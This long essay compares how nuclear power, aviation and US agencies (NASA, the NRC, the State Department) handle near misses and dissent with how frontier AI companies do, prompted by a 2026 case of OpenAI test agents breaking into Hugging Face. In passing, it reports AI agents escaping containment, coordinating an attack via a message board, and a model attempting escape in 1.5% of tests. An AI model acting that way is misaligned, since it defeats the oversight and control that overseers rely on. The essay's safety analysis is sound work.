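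Some evidence supports the companies' view that their channels work. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and people investigated each one. The company fixed the first flaw it recognised and disclosed the break-in soon after discovering it. Hindsight may also make the staff look worse than they deserve, because the table above lists only signs that turned out to matter. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its on-call staff handled that week.

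The on-call staff had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, so the warning wasn't lost among false alarms. OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A warning can get lost because no one is sure who should handle it, even if nobody is frightened, defensive or in a hurry.

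To fix this, OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a test. Its new 30-minute rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June if it had covered alerts of that kind. The rule lets activity continue only if the alert is a false alarm, and the on-call staff had established that this one was real.

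## How AI companies differ from nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model launches, thinks incidents like the Hugging Face break-in result from how the company works. In his Atlantic essay of 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI relied on iterative deployment, its name for releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

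Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which plan slowly and keep several layers of protection. He told NPR that if an aircraft mechanic has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, other safeguards stop the mistake from causing a disaster (transcript in WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

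OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That doesn't answer his objection to iterative deployment. The company had defended the method in a 2025 post, which thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI wrote that AI develops through a series of ever more useful systems, and that the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the post biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

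Whether failures are guaranteed depends on how fast a company learns. To illustrate with invented numbers, if every launch had a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one would be 46% over twelve launches and 87% over forty. But if the company learned enough from each launch to halve the risk of the next, the chance of at least one failure would stay below 10% however many launches followed. Robinson thinks the models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of how to control them, so the risk per launch could rise.

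Aviation also learned by trial and error, and pilots say that checklists are written in blood. The industry could learn this way because even after a terrible crash, the rest of it could study the wreckage. Robinson's case is strongest if an AI accident could be much worse than a plane crash. He thinks a major loss of control would do more harm than a single nuclear meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

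### Two near misses that nobody passed on

The American reporting systems in both industries grew out of accidents that sharing news of an earlier near miss could have prevented. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines' pilots.

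The nuclear case began in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. A valve stuck open, and operators misread the symptoms and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was unharmed because it was running at low power. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. In February 1978 he wrote a memo urging the company to send its customers new instructions. Colleagues raised a technical doubt that nobody resolved, and the instructions hadn't gone out by March 1979. That month, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, and the core partly melted.

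Dunn had understood the danger and put it in writing, but his warning stalled inside one company, and the people who needed it worked for other companies.

### Reporting a mistake in aviation

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own errors, but pilots had little reason to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

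Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including mechanics and cabin crew. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify something. The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps this strip and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also removes other identifying details from the report and finally destroys the original. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

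The FAA also promises not to use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence as long as they meet several conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
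- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline a pilot, although many airlines have agreements with their staff and the FAA that limit this.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million safety reports, with over 10,000 usually arriving each month. In February 2026 there were 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. In response to an earlier alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

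These numbers don't measure how safe flying is, because reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify what people write. NASA also can't order anyone to fix a problem and can only make sure that the airport, manufacturer or regulator knows about it.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after Three Mile Island. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that it has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry. Teams that include people from other plants visit each site, watch the work and write up any serious gap as an "area for improvement". INPO also sends reports on events at one plant to all the others, with recommendations.

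After reviewing a plant, INPO scores it from 1 (the best) to 4. It doesn't publish the scores, but plants sometimes announce good ones. Arkansas Nuclear One improved from a 3 to a 1 in two years, according to the IBEW, an electrical workers' union with members there.

Chief executives of nuclear utilities see the scores that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's annual conference, where its president showed the executives how each plant had done, by name. An executive with a bad score had to sit among peers who knew about it and whose own businesses were threatened by the plant's poor performance. The industry's mutual insurer has also taken INPO's ratings into account when setting premiums, so a bad rating could cost a company money.

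The executives care about each other's plants because the public doesn't distinguish much between operators. Place told Gallier that a significant event at any plant, including a newcomer's, creates problems for the whole industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same reason for the utilities' unusual decision to fund and oversee a body with the authority to pressure them.

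Peer pressure has not always worked without regulatory action, though. According to Rees, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its senior management, and both its president and its chief executive left their jobs in 1988.

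### Honest mistakes and the authority to stop

The FAA's conditions are an example of what safety specialists call "just culture", which separates honest error from recklessness. David Marx, an engineer who helped to spread the idea in aviation and medicine, argued that a manager should console someone who made a slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it, and punish someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether another competent person with the same information might have done the same thing. If so, punishing that person will mainly teach colleagues to hide their mistakes.

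OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the hacking test continue on 27 June, would probably pass Reason's test. They had worked out most of what the agents were doing, and nobody had given them a rule for such cases. The October firings are harder to classify, because OpenAI alleges a serious breach but hasn't described it. Just culture works badly when managers decide in private whether somebody's conduct was acceptable. The FAA wrote down its conditions, so pilots can read them before deciding whether to report.

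High-hazard industries, in which one failure can kill many people, also let junior staff stop work. Control-room operators can shut down a reactor without asking an executive, even though an idle reactor can cost its owner a million dollars or more a day. Many airlines expect either pilot to call off a landing that looks wrong, and the other to comply first and discuss it later.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, explains that this authority is real only if the organisation decides beforehand that it will accept a short-term loss and that certain concerns will settle the matter. If staff can object but have to win the argument each time, they will usually lose to the person with the deadline.

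### What AI companies lack

| | US nuclear power | US aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The NRC licenses plants and control-room operators | The FAA certifies aircraft, airlines, pilots and mechanics | No formal US licence to train or release a model |
| Accident data | Few accidents, but decades of shared performance data | Few accidents over millions of flights a year, and a huge store of near misses | Many near misses, mostly in each company's own records |
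| Stability of the technology | Most reactors are decades old | Aircraft types fly for decades | New models every few months |
| Agreed standards | Federal rules, plus INPO's stricter ones | Federal and international rules | Each company writes its own safety framework |
| Shared incident reports | INPO sends them to its members | NASA publishes them without names | Companies mostly choose what to disclose |
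| Who may halt work | Control-room operators and the NRC | Pilots and the FAA | Mainly company leaders, and staff where company rules allow it |

AI companies have many near misses. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But nobody knows how often such attempts would lead to a catastrophe, whereas engineers can estimate fairly well how a cracked wing will fail. Lessons about AI models also go out of date, because a safeguard that contains one model may not contain its successor. In aviation, a warning about a confusing runway helps pilots until someone repaints the runway.

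A pilot's licence carries duties to the public that an employer can't cancel, and the pilot can cite them when refusing to fly. Safety researchers at AI companies have no equivalent licence, so when raising a warning they can cite only their job description and whatever the company has promised.

Competition may be the biggest difference. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another and recommends nuclear power's example. But it also points out that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. In 1979, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they had little to gain from each other's failures. An AI company can win a rival's customers soon after the rival has an accident, so it has less reason to help prevent one, unless it expects the public or the government to punish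 the whole industry.

Nuclear power is starting to have this problem too. Place told Gallier that new reactor companies, with investors behind them and designs to protect, want nondisclosure agreements before they talk to INPO. Place is still trying to persuade them to share what they learn. If INPO succeeds with them, AI companies will have a much closer model to copy than the old utilities.

### Can a good culture be enough?

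The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no culture could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after Three Mile Island, he argued that two properties make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, which means small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, which means one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it was closed, and the operators made things worse by responding sensibly to what they thought was happening.

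Perrow's argument applies to organisations as well as machines. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because only they can see when something odd happens, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central control, because there is no time for discussion. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled can't fully meet both needs. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

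A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that would be expected to fail often but rarely did. From the mid-1980s they spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a Californian nuclear plant. On a carrier's flight deck they found a strict hierarchy that loosened when work became dangerous. Authority then moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the most junior sailor could stop a landing.

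The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, argued in 1987 that culture can resolve Perrow's dilemma. If people share the same assumptions about what matters, they can act on their own and still act consistently, so the organisation keeps central control without having to issue orders from the centre. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

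Both sides have a problem with evidence. Perrow can explain any long safe period by saying that the accident hasn't happened yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations already known for reliability and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they couldn't show that the habits they admired produced the safety. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal, where he had expected the high-reliability theory to do well. He found so many close calls, some involving safety devices, that he sided largely with Perrow, although no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

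Research on high-reliability organisations is less encouraging for AI than it looks. The Berkeley group thought these organisations had avoided trial and error where a single mistake could be catastrophic, and Robinson complains that OpenAI has not. The organisations could avoid it because they understood their technology very well and had practised the same operations thousands of times, whereas frontier AI developers train models whose abilities surprise them.

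AI agents also fit Perrow's description fairly well. Hundreds of them can work together faster than people can read their messages, and they can use a server meant for fetching software as a way out. Unlike reactor parts, which also fail in unexpected combinations, agents can search for gaps in their containment. Slowing the agents down, or stopping them automatically when something looks odd, would loosen the coupling. This seems more promising than relying on staff to stay alert.

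### Two industries that ignored their own warnings

Davis-Besse had another near miss in March 2002, when workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's cooling water.

Staff had seen the signs for years and reported many of them. Rust clogged the filters in the plant's radiation monitors so quickly that workers sometimes changed them every day or two, though they normally lasted weeks. A photograph from a shutdown in 2000 shows reddish streaks running down the lid. Managers had the filters changed and some of the deposits removed, but they repeatedly postponed cutting the larger openings that engineers had proposed about a decade earlier, which would have allowed a full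 inspection. Each report led to a small repair, and nobody with authority insisted on finding out where the rust came from.

INPO and the NRC had also inspected the plant regularly and missed the corrosion. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but then accepted the owner's request to keep it running until February. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, said managers had refused him the time to finish cleaning the reactor lid in 2000. The owner fired him in 2002, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to mislead the NRC.

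At Boeing, the warnings concerned the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. In a 2015 email that a congressional committee made public at a hearing in October 2019, a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and Kroll and colleagues attribute this kind of decision to business pressure. They write that Boeing cited the software's good record on a military tanker, although it worked differently on the MAX and pilots hadn't heard about the differences.

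In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, asked the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but the line kept running. Pierson, a former navy officer, later told Congress that he had said the military would have stopped in such conditions, and that his boss had replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. No investigation has shown that factory mistakes caused the crashes, so he may have been warning about a separate problem.

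In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain who flew the aircraft reported to NASA's ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. Sometimes the warning is in data already collected. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators counted more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when planes and helicopters there had passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

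None of these looks like the kind of accident Perrow thought unavoidable, in which nobody could have foreseen the combination of faults. Employees or instruments had detected each problem beforehand. This is some evidence that culture matters, since people could have acted, but these failures all happened in the industries that Robinson wants AI companies to imitate. Those industries still have a very good safety record. US airlines had gone almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash until the 2025 collision. A reporting system at an AI company may likewise get warnings to the right people more often, but those people may still be unwilling to act.

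### What AI companies could copy

The authority to stop work transfers best, because a company can introduce it without its rivals' agreement. Kroll and colleagues point to an example from the technology industry, site reliability engineering, in which a team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. If it uses up those minutes, the team stops launching new features until the service recovers. Executives can often overrule this, but they must then explain why in a written review. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is similar, and the company could extend it to serious concerns from employees.

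Just culture is also within one company's power, as long as somebody other than the accused person's boss decides which errors were honest.

A confidential reporting system would need more changes to work at AI companies. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in one month, so a report with the name removed is hard to trace to its writer. At an AI company, a report about the monitoring of one hacking test might have only five possible writers. The FAA could also waive the penalties that pilots feared, but AI employees mostly fear their employers, and no outside agency can waive a dismissal. A shared system could still work for incidents that many people at several companies would recognise, such as AI agents leaving each other messages.

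An AI equivalent of INPO would be the hardest to build. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, chemical companies started a similar programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside inspectors or penalties. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution no faster than other companies, and possibly more slowly. INPO has inspectors, its members have a strong common interest, and the NRC has a performance category that requires a reactor to shut down. Without those advantages, an AI version would probably resemble Responsible Care.

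David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that a safety culture usually depends on agreement about what the dangers are, which AI researchers don't have. It also helps if people face the danger themselves, as pilots do, whereas most of the harm from AI would come later and fall on others. High-hazard industries keep people careful with routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known risks better than new ones. Manheim still thought culture worth pursuing, because without it companies reduce audits and standards to box-ticking. He suggested audits and deliberate attacks on a company's own systems, which could at least make a lack of safety widely known.

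Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical that anyone can deliberately build a culture. They warn against treating culture like an operating system to be installed, since it grows out of who has power and what the company rewards. Appointing an official critic may not be enough, for example, because experiments on team discussions suggest that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is an exercise. The critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions.

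Kroll and colleagues disagree with Robinson about how new the problem is. Robinson told AI companies both to borrow expertise from other fields and to develop new science before building much more capable models, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Kroll and colleagues think existing safety science already covers most of what is needed, and they reject the idea of AI itself as a source of catastrophe. The events of summer 2026 give both views some support. Poor communication between teams, which let the message board survive, is a familiar cause of accidents, but the nuclear and aviation literature did not prepare anyone for agents that organised an attack on another company.

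Drills are useful on either view. A company could plant a fake message board in one of its own tests without telling the staff on call, and time how long it takes for someone who can stop the test to hear about it.

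## How AI companies differ from government agencies

Three US government agencies, NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the State Department, have detailed rules and formal channels for employees who think a decision is wrong. Their working conditions should also make it easier to give a warning than at an AI company. Even so, NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised safety concerns.

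### Conditions of employment

| | US career official | Employee of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Job security | Can usually appeal a dismissal to an independent board | Company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason |
| Pay | Salary on a public scale | Salary plus shares, which may be worth much more |
| Records | Law requires agencies to document their decisions | Company mostly chooses what to write down |
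| Internal watchdog | Inspector general with a legal right to see agency files | Whoever the company appoints |
| Legislature | Committees question officials routinely and control the budget | Committees can question a company, but seldom do |
| Secrecy | Criminal penalties for leaking classified material, but lawful routes to Congress | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law |
| Hierarchy | Many ranks, and a strong habit of going through one's boss | Fewer ranks, and easier access to executives |
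| Person at the top | An appointee with powers limited by law | Often a founder, whom the board may be unable to remove |

The biggest difference is probably that staff at AI companies can own shares in their employer, whereas a NASA engineer's pay doesn't change when a launch is delayed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer at an AI company owns $2 million of its shares and will receive another $1 million by staying. If the engineer's warning delays a product launch and the share price falls by 3%, the engineer loses $90,000 across the two holdings. If the company fires the engineer, the engineer loses the $1 million not yet received. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but only until they sell.

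Officials also expect outsiders to question them. In 2024, congressional staff interviewed the head of the office that runs the State Department's dissent channel, and a staff member reminded him that no House rule kept the interview confidential (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024)). Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about its October firings, but they were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer.

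Employees can raise concerns with senior leaders more easily at AI companies than at government agencies. Two OpenAI employees could email the top executives directly about monitoring, which a junior official would hesitate to do. But those executives had no duty to investigate or give reasons. A founder can also be harder to challenge than an agency head. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him.

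### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop NASA from launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each rocket. The forecast was for freezing weather, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

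On a conference call with NASA, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, when hot gas had blown past an O-ring. NASA's managers objected that gas had also got past one on a launch at 75°F. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. A joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds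 after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had access to better evidence than they presented. They had concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights and found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

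(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and nobody put the numbers together.

Boisjoly and McDonald worked for Thiokol, a contractor, so they had less protection than NASA's own staff. Thiokol sidelined McDonald after he testified. After members of Congress threatened its future contracts, the company restored him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Few AI companies depend on the government enough for such a threat to work.

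### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She first suspected that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that following them had led to the launch.

Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster starts years before the launch. The designers hadn't expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but in 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a burned ring. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. They formally classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next damaged ring was within the range they had accepted, and when worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and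 widened the range. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance.

This happened without anyone hiding the damage. Engineers reported it, and managers reviewed it before later launches. Kroll and colleagues add that knowledge of the risk was scattered among many teams at NASA and its contractors.

The night before the launch, NASA's rules put the engineers at a disadvantage. NASA expected contractors to support a recommendation with numbers, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. Managers had often challenged contractors' analyses just as toughly, usually to make sure a launch was safe. After Thiokol changed its recommendation, Mulloy believed the rules didn't require him to tell his superiors about the disagreement.

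The presidential commission put more weight on pressure, finding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan didn't deny the pressure, but thought it had shaped the rules and habits long before the launch decision. If she is right, punishing people who broke rules would not have prevented the Challenger accident.

An AI company could fall into the same pattern. If a model tried to escape in 1% of its tests and did no harm, the company might accept that rate and judge the next model against it. Writing down the acceptable rate before testing would help, as long as nobody could raise it just because a model had failed.

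### Columbia and the burden of proof

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. NASA had specified that no debris should hit the shuttle. But fuel tanks had shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem.

Engineers couldn't judge the damage to Columbia's wing from the launch film, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. The board that investigated the accident counted three separate requests for pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who had a formal requirement for them, found no one who did, and dropped the matter. The engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. Columbia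 broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia board found that managers had asked engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual practice was to demand proof that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was. Boisjoly had described the same reversal to the Challenger commission. The Columbia board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had found the hole early enough.

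The burden of proof hardly matters when the evidence is clear, but when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for a new technology, the side with the burden loses. An AI company that releases a model unless somebody proves it dangerous will therefore release nearly every model, while one that demands complete proof of safety will release none.

Rocha's team had enough evidence to justify a simple check, such as a photograph, but not enough to show that the crew needed rescuing. Similarly, the two OpenAI employees who worried about monitoring shouldn't have had to prove that agents would escape before somebody checked which tests had no monitors.

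### How the three dissent channels work

The channels differ most in how much the agency owes the dissenter.

| | NASA's Formal Dissent | NRC's Differing Professional Opinion | State Department's Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | A higher manager, then each level above on appeal | A senior official, after an independent panel reports | The Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff |
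| By when | No fixed limit | Target of 11–21 business days, down from 135 | Full reply in 30–60 working days |
| Who sees the record | The dissenter, the managers and the project's files | NRC staff, and the public if the dissenter asks and managers agree | Senior officials, with strict limits on circulation |
| Known use | No central count | About three a year in 2010–2018 | Almost nine a year in 1972–2017 |

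NASA's dissenting opinion process and a related safeguard, technical authority, grew out of the Columbia accident board's findings (NASA, 2013). The two sides write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explains that managers record their decision, give it to the dissenter and add it to the project's files. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs the agency. Work on the disputed decision usually stops in the meantime, but a manager may continue if they accept responsibility for the risk.

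NASA's technical authorities are senior specialists in engineering, safety or health who answer to the Administrator through a separate chain of command and aren't funded by the projects they check. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project's managers must follow a technical authority's instructions about that authority's own technical requirements or take the dispute to a higher level.

The system had a hard test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break away from part of its tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could wait for rescue at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove he was right. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew about the objections and took responsibility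 for rejecting them.

It is hard to tell how often the process works this well. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group POGO, found that NASA kept no central record of dissents. The manager of a NASA flight safety office told POGO that at least two dissents had reached the Administrator. The manager also said that NASA had surveyed staff about the process, but the review gives no figures on fear of reprisal.

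The NRC created its channel in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, to let employees and contractors challenge an established position. A separate "non-concurrence" process covers decisions that staff are still making. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, a panel of experts who had no part in the dispute reviews the challenge (NRC 2023). The dissenter can suggest panel members, and normally at least one of them serves. The senior official must then give written reasons that an independent reader could follow. Employees can appeal, but contractors can't. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years.

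Government employees who dissent sometimes win. In 2019, an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who had questioned its treatment of reactor fuel lost at first but appealed. The agency then clarified its policies and thanked him.

The surveys are much less encouraging. Everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had used the channel reported a negative consequence, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said it had led to a worse performance rating. Both groups were small, and the surveys recorded what people believed had happened to them, not proven retaliation. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, which is better evidence about the culture, 20% of respondents didn't believe they could raise concerns without fear.

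The inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hasn't always protected dissenters. In 2012 the NRC engineer Lawrence Criscione sent Congress a report on the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam. His superiors complained to the inspector general, who referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job.

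The State Department's Dissent Channel dates from the Vietnam War. American staff can write directly to the Secretary of State's policy planners, and no supervisor can stop or change the message, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2011). The planners have two working days to acknowledge it and up to 60 to give a substantive reply (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*). They don't have to investigate the problem or settle the dispute.

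Thomas Boyatt, who ran the office for Cyprus, used the channel in 1974 to oppose US policy there. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, he lost that post within days, and the reply he received five months later only acknowledged his memo. Congress subpoenaed the memo, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a version mixed with other text. The public could not read Boyatt's memo for more than 30 years.

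POGO found several later cases in which dissenters received replies that only restated the existing policy. In Westrum's typology, this would count as neglecting the messenger. The department's inspector general has confirmed some cases of retaliation, including one by an ambassador against two subordinates in 1994. She received a reprimand and kept her post. No one has published a survey of the channel's users, so outsiders cannot tell how common such cases are.

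Berndt and Holzer defend the channel in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. They argue that messages often feed into policy discussions or change how leaders think about a problem years later, and that confidentiality lets people write frankly. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel, so they had seen messages that critics hadn't, which also means that outsiders can't check most of their examples.

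### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for deciding a Differing Professional Opinion by more than 80%. Staff now rank each dispute by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already settled it, and work on it full-time. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Mike King, the NRC's top career manager, said reviews had been slow and many of the issues weren't very significant for safety. Two trials averaged 7.5 business days, but both used the separate non-concurrence process.

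Slowness was not the main complaint of the dissenters who used the process. In 2013, 89% of those who answered a survey thought the panel's review was timely, and in 2018 most cared more about whether the process worked than how long it took. A faster answer is still better if it is equally thorough.

Job security at the NRC has also weakened. President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, the first such firing in the agency's history. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that some staff were afraid they would lose their jobs if they disagreed. At a meeting on nuclear policy, an Energy Department lawyer had told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". By May the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). Talking Points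 Memo's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Terminates Union Agreement* reports that the agency has also ended its union contract. The contract had given staff one way to challenge retaliation.

In January 2025, Trump fired the State Department's inspector general and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. *As global crises multiply* (Hansler, 2026) reports that the department finalised the dismissal of nearly 250 foreign service officers in May 2026. A spokesman said the cuts removed redundant positions and hadn't weakened the department. But a writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) had argued that officers dissent less when their careers feel insecure. *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the head of policy planning, whose office answers dissenters, lost that job in October 2026 after internal criticism of his role.

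More than 280 current and former NASA employees signed a public letter of dissent in July 2025, many of them anonymously. They objected to any change to NASA's technical authority made for reasons other than safety, and warned of a culture of "organizational silence". Staff who trusted the formal process for raising concerns would have had less reason to publish a letter.

An official's protection depends partly on who holds power, and the gap in protection between officials and AI employees has narrowed, though none of this shows that officials are now as exposed.

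### Are agencies slower and no more candid?

Defenders of AI companies could argue that these agencies are a poor model. Most Differing Professional Opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, longer than many AI models stay current. NASA said in 2014 that non-critical cases in its anonymous safety reporting system usually took nine to 18 months to close. Former NRC leaders and staff met in June 2025 to discuss the agency's culture, and one of the four sessions covered how to improve its handling of differing opinions (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

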